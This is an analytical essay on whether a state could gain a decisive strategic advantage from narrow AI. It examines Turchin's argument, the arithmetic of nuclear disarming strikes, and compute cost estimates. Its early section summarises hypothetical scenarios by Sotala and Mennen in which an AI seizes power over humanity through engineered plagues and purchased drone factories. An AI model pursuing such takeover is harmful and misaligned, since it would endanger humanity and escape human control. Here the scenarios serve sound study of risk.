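# What a state would need to gain a decisive advantage from narrow AI: money, researchers and coordination

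## What is a narrow-AI decisive advantage, and why is it said to depend on resources?

A narrow-AI decisive advantage is a hypothetical lead that would let one state dominate all others using AI systems that are each good at only one kind of task. Most writing on AI and world power concerns machines that would match or exceed people at nearly everything. In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who writes on risks to humanity's survival, suggested that a large enough collection of narrow systems might give a state this advantage before such machines exist. In his view, the project would be so large that only a state with enough money, people and ability to make the systems work together could complete it. He thought only the United States and China were in a position to try.

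### The terms

An AI system is narrow if it performs well on one kind of task and cannot do most others. A program that finds ships in satellite images is narrow because it cannot steer a drone or draft an order. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes two military cases. Ukraine's forces run models with a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia boards about fourteen times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. The second case is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin meant for training a detector to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) catalogues several kinds of military system, including programs that process intelligence, programs that recommend targets, and autonomous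 systems. A system that does one of these jobs well will not necessarily do the others well.

A general-purpose model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, and the most capable ones are called frontier models. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can write code, translate, and answer questions about chemistry. The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is not sharp, because an army can use a general-purpose model for a single narrow job. An advantage counts as a narrow-AI advantage if it does not depend on any system being able to do such a wide range of tasks.

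Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, which the United States could in theory have used to make itself an unchallengeable world government, according to *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in Dialogue Review. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter, objected that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The United States never made the attempt, so it is unclear whether even sole possession of the world's most destructive weapon gave it a decisive advantage.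 The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

A lead that falls short of this is called a major strategic advantage. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defined it as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people. A group that could release an engineered plague but could not rule the survivors would have a major advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala's definition measures harm, whereas Turchin uses the term more loosely for a lead that brings great power without dominance over everyone. The looser sense is more useful for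 comparing states.

### Advantage without self-improvement

Bostrom's best-known route to world domination is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a still better one, until the leading project is far ahead of its rivals. Narrow AI cannot follow this route, since a system that finds ships in photographs cannot design its successor. Two short essays argued that there are other routes.

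Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that a "hard takeoff", a rise to superhuman ability within a relatively short time, would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but is not necessary. An AI needs only enough skill, compared with people, in some offensive capability to overcome humanity's defences. He imagined an AI that is superb at biological warfare and only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that human medicine cannot contain, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to take over what is left. The AI might not need a large edge, because attack is often easier than defence, since a defender must stop every attempt. Sotala added that an attacker that destroys civilisation must be able to rebuild what it needs afterwards, and that indiscriminate attacks are of little use to anyone who shares the target's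 weaknesses.

Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, asked which threshold an AI would cross first. One threshold is being enough better than people at programming AIs, which sets off the explosion. The other is being enough better than people at gaining power over the world. Mennen gave two conditions under which domination could come without an explosion beforehand:

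- AIs turn out to be better at taking over the world than at programming AIs. An AI might spot a weakness that people would never think of, or excel at some other branch of engineering and build machines that out-compete them.
- An AI able to build a more capable successor holds back, because it cannot make sure that the successor would share its preferences.

Mennen supported the first condition by noting that AIs could not yet program AIs well, so the task might prove unusually hard for them. This was reasonable in 2017, but the argument is weaker for today's general-purpose models, which write a good deal of software. Narrow systems meet the condition trivially, since most cannot program at all, so the remaining question is whether they could take over. Mennen thought that an AI that skipped the intelligence explosion would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so its advantage would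 probably be less decisive, slower to arrive and more likely to fail. Several AIs might also gain power over people without having power over each other.

Sotala's and Mennen's essays both concern an AI that acts for itself against humanity. Turchin applies their reasoning to a state, and this change matters more than he allows. A state already has power stations, factories and soldiers, so it need not acquire them by stealth. But its own population can fall ill, so Sotala's plague, the weapon that needs the fewest resources in either essay, would suit it poorly. It would also face other states with AI systems of their own. Turchin does recognise this last difficulty. He writes, in summarising Mennen, that the winner must gain an advantage over other AIs and other nations as well as over people, though Mennen's essay only warns that the outcome may have several winners.

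Kokotajlo (2019) later argued, by analogy with historical cases, that gradual progress could still produce one dominant project. He then added a note to the piece, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, saying he had found "a big mistake" in the original argument, which shows how easily this kind of reasoning can go wrong.

### Turchin's argument from size

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin starts from the premise that nobody knows how to build a safe self-improving superintelligence (an AI far beyond people in ability), and that nobody can stop others from trying, because no world authority can watch every laboratory. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" to guard humanity against such dangers. Turchin objects that this nanny would itself be superintelligent, and so no easier to control than the AI it was meant to prevent. In his weaker alternative,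 a nuclear power would first gain a decisive advantage with narrow AI, most probably (he thinks) inside a secret intelligence agency. It would then impose a worldwide surveillance system, the "AI Police", to find and stop unauthorised AI research.

The part of this that concerns resources takes up only a few sentences. Laid out in order, it is roughly this:

1. Narrow AI can strengthen a state in many separate ways. It might locate an enemy's nuclear weapons, break ciphers, plan strategy as a program plans moves in the board game Go, speed up weapons design, or guide swarms of drones.
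2. For a real decisive advantage, a state would probably have to combine several of these.
3. The only way to guarantee dominance by such a combination is the size of the project.
4. Size depends on investment: money above all, but also minds, and the strategic coordination of the separate projects into one workable system.
5. Only the United States and China seem to have the resources and the determination.

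Turchin's more considered view is that a decisive advantage requires several narrow-AI systems working together, and that the state must also know it is ahead, which requires spying on its rivals first. But elsewhere in the same paper he writes that supremacy in code-breaking alone might be enough to win a third world war, because one side could then read everything the other wrote.

Turchin hardly argues for the step from combination to size, though it is the step that most needs an argument. He puts no figure on the money or the number of people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a better reason in a comment on Bostrom that he contributed to Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread, Christiano wrote, and a small group with a technical lead will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the lead outweighs its smaller size. He reckoned that a team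 with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to out-compete everyone else. By the same crude arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold rise. Christiano meant this as an objection to Bostrom, who thought that a successful AI project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already public. It also explains why Turchin's project has to be big from the start. Bostrom's small team gets its advantage from an AI that improves itself, and narrow AI offers nothing comparable.

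This makes size a plausible necessary condition for a decisive advantage. Turchin's word "guarantee" is too strong, because a state could outspend every rival and still fail to make its systems work together, or succeed at that and still face opponents able to retaliate.

Turchin's historical examples also give his argument little support. He cites the electromechanical machines that broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, the Stuxnet program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's supposed influence on the American election of 2016. The codebreaking machines are the strongest example. They gave the Allies a large advantage in information, but the Allies still had to fight the war. Stuxnet took several years to prepare and struck one kind of target. The Cambridge Analytica example is weak. When Turchin raised it a year earlier in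 the comments under Mennen's essay, another reader quoted a *New York Times* report that, in one of the firm's early tests, more than half of the Oklahoma voters it had identified as supporters of Senator Ted Cruz in fact favoured other candidates. None of the three examples involved a national project that joined many systems together, and none came close to world domination.

Turchin partly concedes the point, writing that most of what he describes would bring only a major advantage, and that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and possibly more violent its use. He attributes to Sotala the view that a decisive advantage requires superintelligence, which is not quite right. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company gains a decisive advantage by following an AI strategy adviser that has certain "crucial capabilities" but has not undergone an intelligence explosion. In the abstract of his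 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala writes that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. But the adviser in his scenario is broad enough to run a corporation's strategy, so it is hard to call it narrow.

Turchin also writes that any decisive advantage would be temporary and might last "no more than one year". He mentions fierce competition in AI research and the approach of general AI as reasons why it would be brief, but he does not derive the one-year figure.

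Turchin says the plan "is not what we recommend" and presents it as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. Carrying it out would mean starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. He would much prefer that countries set up a committee under the United Nations to prevent global risks. In his conclusion, however, he writes that the approach might be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence, whatever its risks.

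### What there is to test

The better-known calls for a national AI project seek general AI or superintelligence rather than narrow AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage". The sums involved in such proposals apply only partly to Turchin's project. Both kinds of project need engineers and chips. But Gupta and Reddie describe Ukrainian models that run on modest hardware, and they argue that specialised data and efficient algorithms can produce military effects without frontier-scale compute (processing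 power). A state's stock of data-centre chips is therefore a poor guide to how well it could find submarines or coordinate drones. The Manhattan Project comparison also implies a single national programme, which may not suit narrow AI.

A distinction from the debate over general AI also applies to narrow AI. In an essay for Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the theoretical thesis that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage from the practical thesis that the United States can achieve it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Turchin's remarks on resources amount to a practical thesis about narrow AI, which could be false for any of several separate reasons even if the theoretical thesis were true.

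Every estimate of the cost of a decisive advantage depends on what the advantage must achieve, since disarming a nuclear rival is a different undertaking from winning a regional war. Money, researchers and coordination are not interchangeable, and it may be impossible to make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Whether only the United States and China have enough of all three is a factual question, and the answer may have changed since 2018. Determination also matters, although no budget measures it. Turchin thought that political conflict and protests by Google's staff were making the United States lose momentum. If the lead lasts a year at most, the state must finish connecting its systems, satisfy itself that it is ahead, and act before its rivals catch up. A military that needs eighteen months to put a working system into general use would lose the lead before it could use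 it.

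## How large would the advantage have to be?

The size of the lead a state needs depends above all on whether its rival has nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival can destroy cities with even the few weapons that survive an attack, so the attacker must eliminate nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or stop them in flight. A much smaller lead may be enough to defeat a rival that has only conventional forces.

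### Why retaliation sets the bar

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains how this capability affects the balance of power. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to its enemy's. A nuclear-armed state can devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to force North Korea to stop its weapons programme. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match,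 which the stronger side wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk.

Fearon deliberately uses "artificial general intelligence" for everything from existing machine learning to superintelligence. If he is right that a state would struggle to eliminate a rival's second-strike capability even with superintelligence, it would be harder with narrow AI.

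Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe three ways to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command networks, so that no order to fire gets through. Or it could build missile defences good enough to make retaliation an empty threat. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. This is very demanding because nine states have nuclear weapons. An American government that wanted to dominate everyone would need to be able to disarm Britain and France as well as Russia and China, or rely on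 their consent.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the rival has N launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. The chance that none survives is p^N, and the expected number of survivors is N(1 − p). The results below assume 300 launchers, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
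|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.99965 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.03 | 97% |

An attack that works 99 times in 100 against each launcher would still leave the rival with at least one launcher about 19 times in 20. For a 90 per cent chance of leaving none, the attack must work against each launcher about 99.96 per cent of the time, or fail once in roughly 2,800 attempts.

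Missile defence lowers the success rate that the strike itself needs. If each launcher holds one missile, and the attacker's defences stop nine out of ten of the missiles that survive, then a strike with p = 0.99 does as well as one with p = 0.999 and no defences, and the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 to 74 per cent. A defence that could not stop a full arsenal might therefore still be valuable after a first strike has destroyed most of it. But some launchers carry far more than one missile. Winter-Levy puts the load of a single submarine at up to 200 warheads, and one surviving submarine could overwhelm such a defence.

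Failures are often not independent, because they can have a common cause, such as a flaw in the program that tells real launchers from fake ones. In an extreme case, the whole system works perfectly 99 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still has a 0.99 chance of destruction and the expected number of survivors is still three, but there is now a 99 per cent chance that none survive and a 1 per cent chance that all 300 do. Assuming independence understates both of these chances. In other cases it can make the attacker's prospects look better than they are. Two independent shots at each launcher would raise p from 0.99 to 0.9999, but if the first missed because the launcher had moved, the second will probably miss too. Later attacks are also less likely to succeed than earlier ones because the rival may fire its remaining missiles once the first explosions give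 warning.

The attacker also has to know p. By a standard statistical rule, it would need about 8,500 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was no higher than one in 2,800. No state can hold even one realistic trial against a rival's actual submarines and missile trucks. Fearon argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together, so he cannot see how any AI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

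A state may not need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about this. Most academic theorists of deterrence think the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters, because a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This is surely true, and it somewhat reduces the advantage a state would need. But it is a more convincing reason to limit losses in an unavoidable war than to start one. A government seeking world domination would have to decide in advance that domination was worth losing several of its own cities.

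### Four routes, and the hardware each needs

Most of Turchin's proposed uses of narrow AI fall under better knowledge of where enemy forces are, cyber operations, mass-produced autonomous weapons, and better planning. Each of these also depends on things other than the AI.

Locating the rival's forces is the route best suited to narrow AI. States already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. A system trained on pictures of missile trucks could go through the images quickly and shrink the area an attacker has to search. Another might combine faint readings from several kinds of sensor to estimate a submarine's position. But no program can find an object that no sensor has detected, so the state also needs enough satellites, and sensors across huge areas of ocean, some patrolled by the rival. It also needs weapons that arrive before the target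 moves. Winter-Levy points out that rivals may not notice if a state merely gets more out of data it already collects. They will notice a large new satellite fleet or an ocean full of sensors, and will have time to respond.

In cyber operations, AI can help find software flaws and exploit them quickly. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers this the most plausible area for AI to outperform people significantly, and Winter-Levy finds it the hardest to assess. The attacker needs little hardware of its own, but it needs lasting, undetected access to the rival's networks and detailed knowledge of how they work. States keep their most important systems physically separate from other networks (air-gapping), and Weisiger sees no reliable way to get past this separation. American nuclear command alone consists of more than 150 systems. An attacker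 cannot rehearse on the real systems without appearing to start a nuclear war, so it must practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. Even a successful attack would probably have only temporary effects, and Fearon concludes that a state that disabled a rival's communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Autonomous weapons depend more on industry. AI can let one operator direct many cheap drones, or let them fly without an operator. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The analysis uses a model from the First World War, presumably Frederick Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. A side with twice as many weapons can therefore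 match an enemy whose weapons are four times as effective. The law assumes that every weapon can reach the enemy at once, which real drones often cannot do. But if it holds even roughly, much of the benefit of AI comes from making large numbers of drones usable, and producing that many takes factories. Weisiger adds that armies lose such equipment quickly, so the rate of resupply limits what they can do with it. Drones are also not an obvious way to disarm a nuclear power, since they would have to reach weapons deep inside its territory or under the sea. Ukraine attacked bombers on Russian airfields with drones, but it had to smuggle the drones into Russia first.

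Planning needs the least new equipment, but it is also the least certain route to a decisive advantage. Turchin's comparison with Go requires a perfect model of the real world, which he admits is unlikely without general AI. The main difficulty is the opponent. Weisiger notes that armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant, but if the French and British had recognised the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Even if an AI found the best plan available, it would still be a gamble. Fearon points out that if a general chooses the direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict it before the order goes out.

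### Are nuclear arsenals becoming vulnerable?

The best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technological advances were making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce means strikes that disarm an enemy by destroying its nuclear weapons (*The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, 2016). States have protected those weapons mainly by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by concealing them. According to the 2017 paper's abstract, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce abilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

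This helps Turchin's case, because accuracy and sensing do not require general intelligence. But an arsenal can be far more vulnerable than it used to be and still be able to retaliate. In a 2018 letter to the editor on the American Physical Society's website, a group of physicists raised a related objection, that Lieber and Press had not compared what hiders and seekers would each gain and so had not shown that seekers would come out ahead. Sensor networks may become more vulnerable to electronic attack, and anti-satellite weapons are improving.

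More recent wars provide better evidence against the view that mobile weapons are safe. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers. It also warns that China's new silo-based missiles leave its forces more vulnerable than one would expect from their numbers. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it kept firing missiles at Israel during the campaign, which an attacker can tolerate if the warheads are conventional.

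Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike reliable, partly because the defender's remedies are often cheap. A state can build decoys that look and behave like missile trucks, put netting over roads, or move its launchers at night and in cloudy weather. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Submarines are even harder to find, since seawater blocks radar and modern boats are very quiet. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit might not destroy them, so better tracking doesn't help. Winter-Levy concedes that an attacker can sometimes gain an opening. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough for a splendid first strike.

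A state can also change its launch policy to fire on warning, before the attacker's weapons land, or give lower-ranking officers authority to retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response if the commander judges that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. These measures make retaliation more certain, but some of them also make an accident more likely. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an account of the *Foreign Affairs* article, mentions the same danger, noting that states that distrust their command systems may want fewer steps before a counterattack.

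RAND's recent work mostly supports the sceptics. Fearon reports that Edward Geist of RAND argued in 2023 that combining sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far, but the sceptics' practical case does not depend on Geist's claim. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and advises the American military to use AI for deception, among other things, so AI may help forces hide as well as help their enemies find them.

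*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most developed recent argument on the other side. Pimpale says an attacker must simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks these tasks have been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, which would let the leading state build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to respond.

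Pimpale answers the usual objection that AI cannot provide the hardware. But his argument depends on a very capable general-purpose model that can do most of the intellectual work in several branches of engineering, along with contracts and regulatory paperwork. If he is right, general AI might threaten deterrence, but that lends little support to the claim that a collection of narrow systems could. His forecast also assumes a large gap between the two sides, which rivals would have some years to close or offset. The sceptics have the stronger case on narrow AI, though it is weaker when the rival has a small arsenal with few mobile launchers and no submarines at sea.

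### Rivals without nuclear weapons, and regional dominance

The same technology gives a state a much larger advantage when nobody can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Destroying 270 of an enemy's 300 missile launchers would be a great success if the missiles were conventional, but leaving 30 nuclear launchers intact would be catastrophic. Fearon says early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that the first armies to exploit AI on the battlefield will be able to take some territory in a similar way.

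How much AI helps depends on the opponent. Weisiger expects it to widen the gap between modern armies and those unprepared for modern war, which was already wide when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. He expects real but smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks only the best AI. Fearon suspects that better surveillance and targeting will favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. Many of the richest non-nuclear states have a nuclear-armed ally. An attack on Japan or Germany might bring American nuclear weapons into the war, and the attacker could then need as large an advantage as it would against a nuclear-armed state.

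A state can also win battles without gaining control of a country. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose the government it wanted in either. Weisiger thinks AI could make occupation harder, because people who suspect that every message is AI-generated propaganda may resist more stubbornly.

Regional dominance over a nuclear rival lies between these cases. To take Taiwan, for example, China would have to disable enough American forces in the western Pacific to make intervention too slow or its losses too high, but it would not have to eliminate America's arsenal. Fearon considers those forces already dangerously exposed to Chinese missiles, so better targeting might be enough to decide such a contest. But the losing side would keep its nuclear weapons and might threaten to use them, so the result would also depend on which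 side cared more about the island. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* predicts that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars will become much harder than most analysts believe. If so, even a limited victory could be very dangerous for the winner. Success would give China a major strategic advantage, but China would still be unable to dictate terms to the United States at home.

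### Knowing that one is ahead

A state with a large enough lead would also have to know that it had one, which can be hard. Turchin gives an example from 1947, when the United States still had its nuclear monopoly and the Soviet Union hinted that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret. The hint took almost no effort, and it made the American advantage harder to rely on.

Turchin's answer is to spy on rivals first, following the example of the wartime codebreakers. But Germany kept trusting Enigma while the Allies read its messages, and a state that is confident in its AI today could be misjudging its own position just as badly. Intercepted messages reveal what a rival believes about its weapons, but they may not reveal whether those weapons would work, or where a submarine is when its own headquarters does not know exactly.

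A state may be unsure even of its own systems. Fearon observes that when something goes wrong in a heavily computerised force, its commanders may be unable to tell an ordinary fault from enemy sabotage. This should make them less willing to begin complex operations. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers reported that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that belief. American leaders did not launch such a strike even when they had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, partly because they did not think the public would tolerate it.

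Uncertainty restrains a state that thinks it is ahead, but it can frighten one that thinks it is falling behind. A RAND report quoted by Government Executive (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security. General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says much the same about an AI that could reliably locate submarines. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its real abilities. According to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), the difficulty of judging how AI affects the military balance itself creates nuclear risk, because it shapes leaders' choices. A state therefore needs a far smaller advantage to frighten a rival into building more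 weapons or striking first than to disarm it, and a project aimed at dominance could easily provoke the rival without ever gaining the ability to disarm it.

### What the project would have to build

To destroy a single launcher, an attacker must detect it, tell it apart from decoys, follow it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it. If all five steps must succeed and are equally reliable, a p of 0.99965 requires each step to work with a probability of about 0.99993, which means failing roughly once in 14,000 attempts. An excellent detector does not help much if the link to the weapon fails once in a hundred attempts.

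Chinese military writers have reached a similar view of where the difficulty lies, though their aims are more modest. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the PLA, China's armed forces. Many of the articles concern combining information from different services and using AI throughout the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The writers also complain of scarce data and inadequate algorithms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such articles may be poor evidence of what the PLA can actually do, but the writers treat integration as a central task for ordinary warfare, where an army can tolerate many failures.

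Turchin's suggestion that code-breaking alone might win a world war looks wrong for a war between nuclear powers, because a state that could read every enemy message would still need to find and destroy weapons whose positions nobody had transmitted. For a decisive advantage, it would need detectors, secure communications, planning systems, missiles and probably defences, all working together on the first attempt.

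## How much money would it take?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost a state to dominate other states with narrow AI. Existing estimates cover either large general-purpose models or particular weapons programmes, but they are enough to set rough bounds. These suggest that the AI itself would be fairly cheap. Most of the money would go on sensors, weapons and defences, and even a $1.2 trillion missile shield would not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

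### National projects as a yardstick

People who call for a national AI project usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what spending on that scale would buy. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, and the same share today would be about $122 billion a year. NASA took about 0.8 per cent at Apollo's peak, equivalent to $244 billion. Adjusting the original budgets only for inflation would give much smaller sums, because the American economy is now far larger in real terms.

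Berg and Ho then ask how large a model the Apollo figure could train. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 per cent of it goes on hardware.
2. Each dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second, and this improves by 30 per cent a year. Three years of purchases therefore provide about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
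3. The chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.
4. Lower-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for training, doubles the speed.

The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 6,000 times what Berg and Ho think went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A second method starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, the largest maker, could be expected to sell in the United States. By this method, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, and could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The training figure looks somewhat high. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, as in the first method, they would perform a little under 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is close to Berg and Ho's headline figure.

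Their electricity estimate looks too low. They put it at 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with average demand of 5.7 GW in New York City, and conclude that power would not limit the project. But they appear to assume that a chip working at 40 per cent of its maximum speed draws only 40 per cent of its maximum power. A busy chip draws most of its maximum power even when it falls short of its maximum speed, and without that discount the same calculation gives about 18 GW. Construction costs also suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that data centres cost about $44 billion to build for each gigawatt of server power, so three years of Apollo-scale spending would pay for roughly 17 GW.

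Berg and Ho list several reasons to doubt their estimate. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could both provoke a national project and cut off its hardware. Buying on this scale would push up prices. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten them. The estimate assumes that the investment and political support are available.

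Private spending has overtaken the benchmark since July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled that year. If growth continued at anything like that rate, the world passed Berg and Ho's 27 million during 2026. Global investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo figure. A government that spent $244 billion a year on chips would therefore be one large customer among several. To get far ahead in compute, it would also have to take over chips that companies already own, as Berg and Ho assume it would.

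A larger budget does not always bring faster results. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. A developer can rent up to $30 million of compute almost immediately. A new data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a new chip factory, which becomes necessary at around $300 billion, takes four or five years. Some projects are faster. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. These delays matter less for narrow AI, because a state could train many of its specialised models on hardware available within days.

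All of these sums are for one enormous general-purpose model. The Epoch figure is far too high an estimate for the AI in Turchin's project, and it leaves out the cost of everything the AI would have to work with.

### Where the money goes in a narrow system

The cost of developing general-purpose models is mostly computing and salaries. In an older study of GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and similar models, Epoch AI found that hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent of development costs, research staff for 29 to 49 per cent, and energy for the small remainder. Most of the computing is used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released.

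The costs of a narrow system can be very different, because the most expensive part may be the data. For example, John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the time, Google charged cloud customers about a dollar per core-hour, so an outsider could have rented the same 34,000 or so core-hours for roughly $34,000. DeepMind surely spent much more on experiments and salaries, but even a total a thousand times higher would be only $34 million.

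The program learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures at the time. Biologists had worked out each one by experiment, often over months or years. The archive's American branch assumes that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000, so redoing the whole collection would cost around $17 billion. This is 500 times the generous allowance for developing the program.

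Governments and companies, not DeepMind, spent the $17 billion, over half a century and for other reasons. Many of the structures resemble one another, so a programme designed only to train AlphaFold could have managed with fewer. Still, AlphaFold was cheap because others had already paid for its training data, so a state should not judge the cost of a narrow system by its training run.

No public archive holds recordings of a rival's submarines or verified pictures of its hidden missile trucks, so a military would have to collect most of this data itself. Labelling it need not be expensive, since a hundred million labels at an assumed ten dollars each would cost $1 billion. Collection could be expensive, because a navy may have to follow a single submarine for weeks with one of its own to record it properly. Somebody must also establish what each recording or image shows, which may be impossible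 for a shape under camouflage netting.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, concludes from the last decade of research that deep learning will solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough computing power and data. If that is right, being able to measure success matters as much as computing power and data. Researchers can check a program's answers about proteins against experiments, but a rival that builds good decoys is deliberately removing the answers needed to check a program that looks for real targets.

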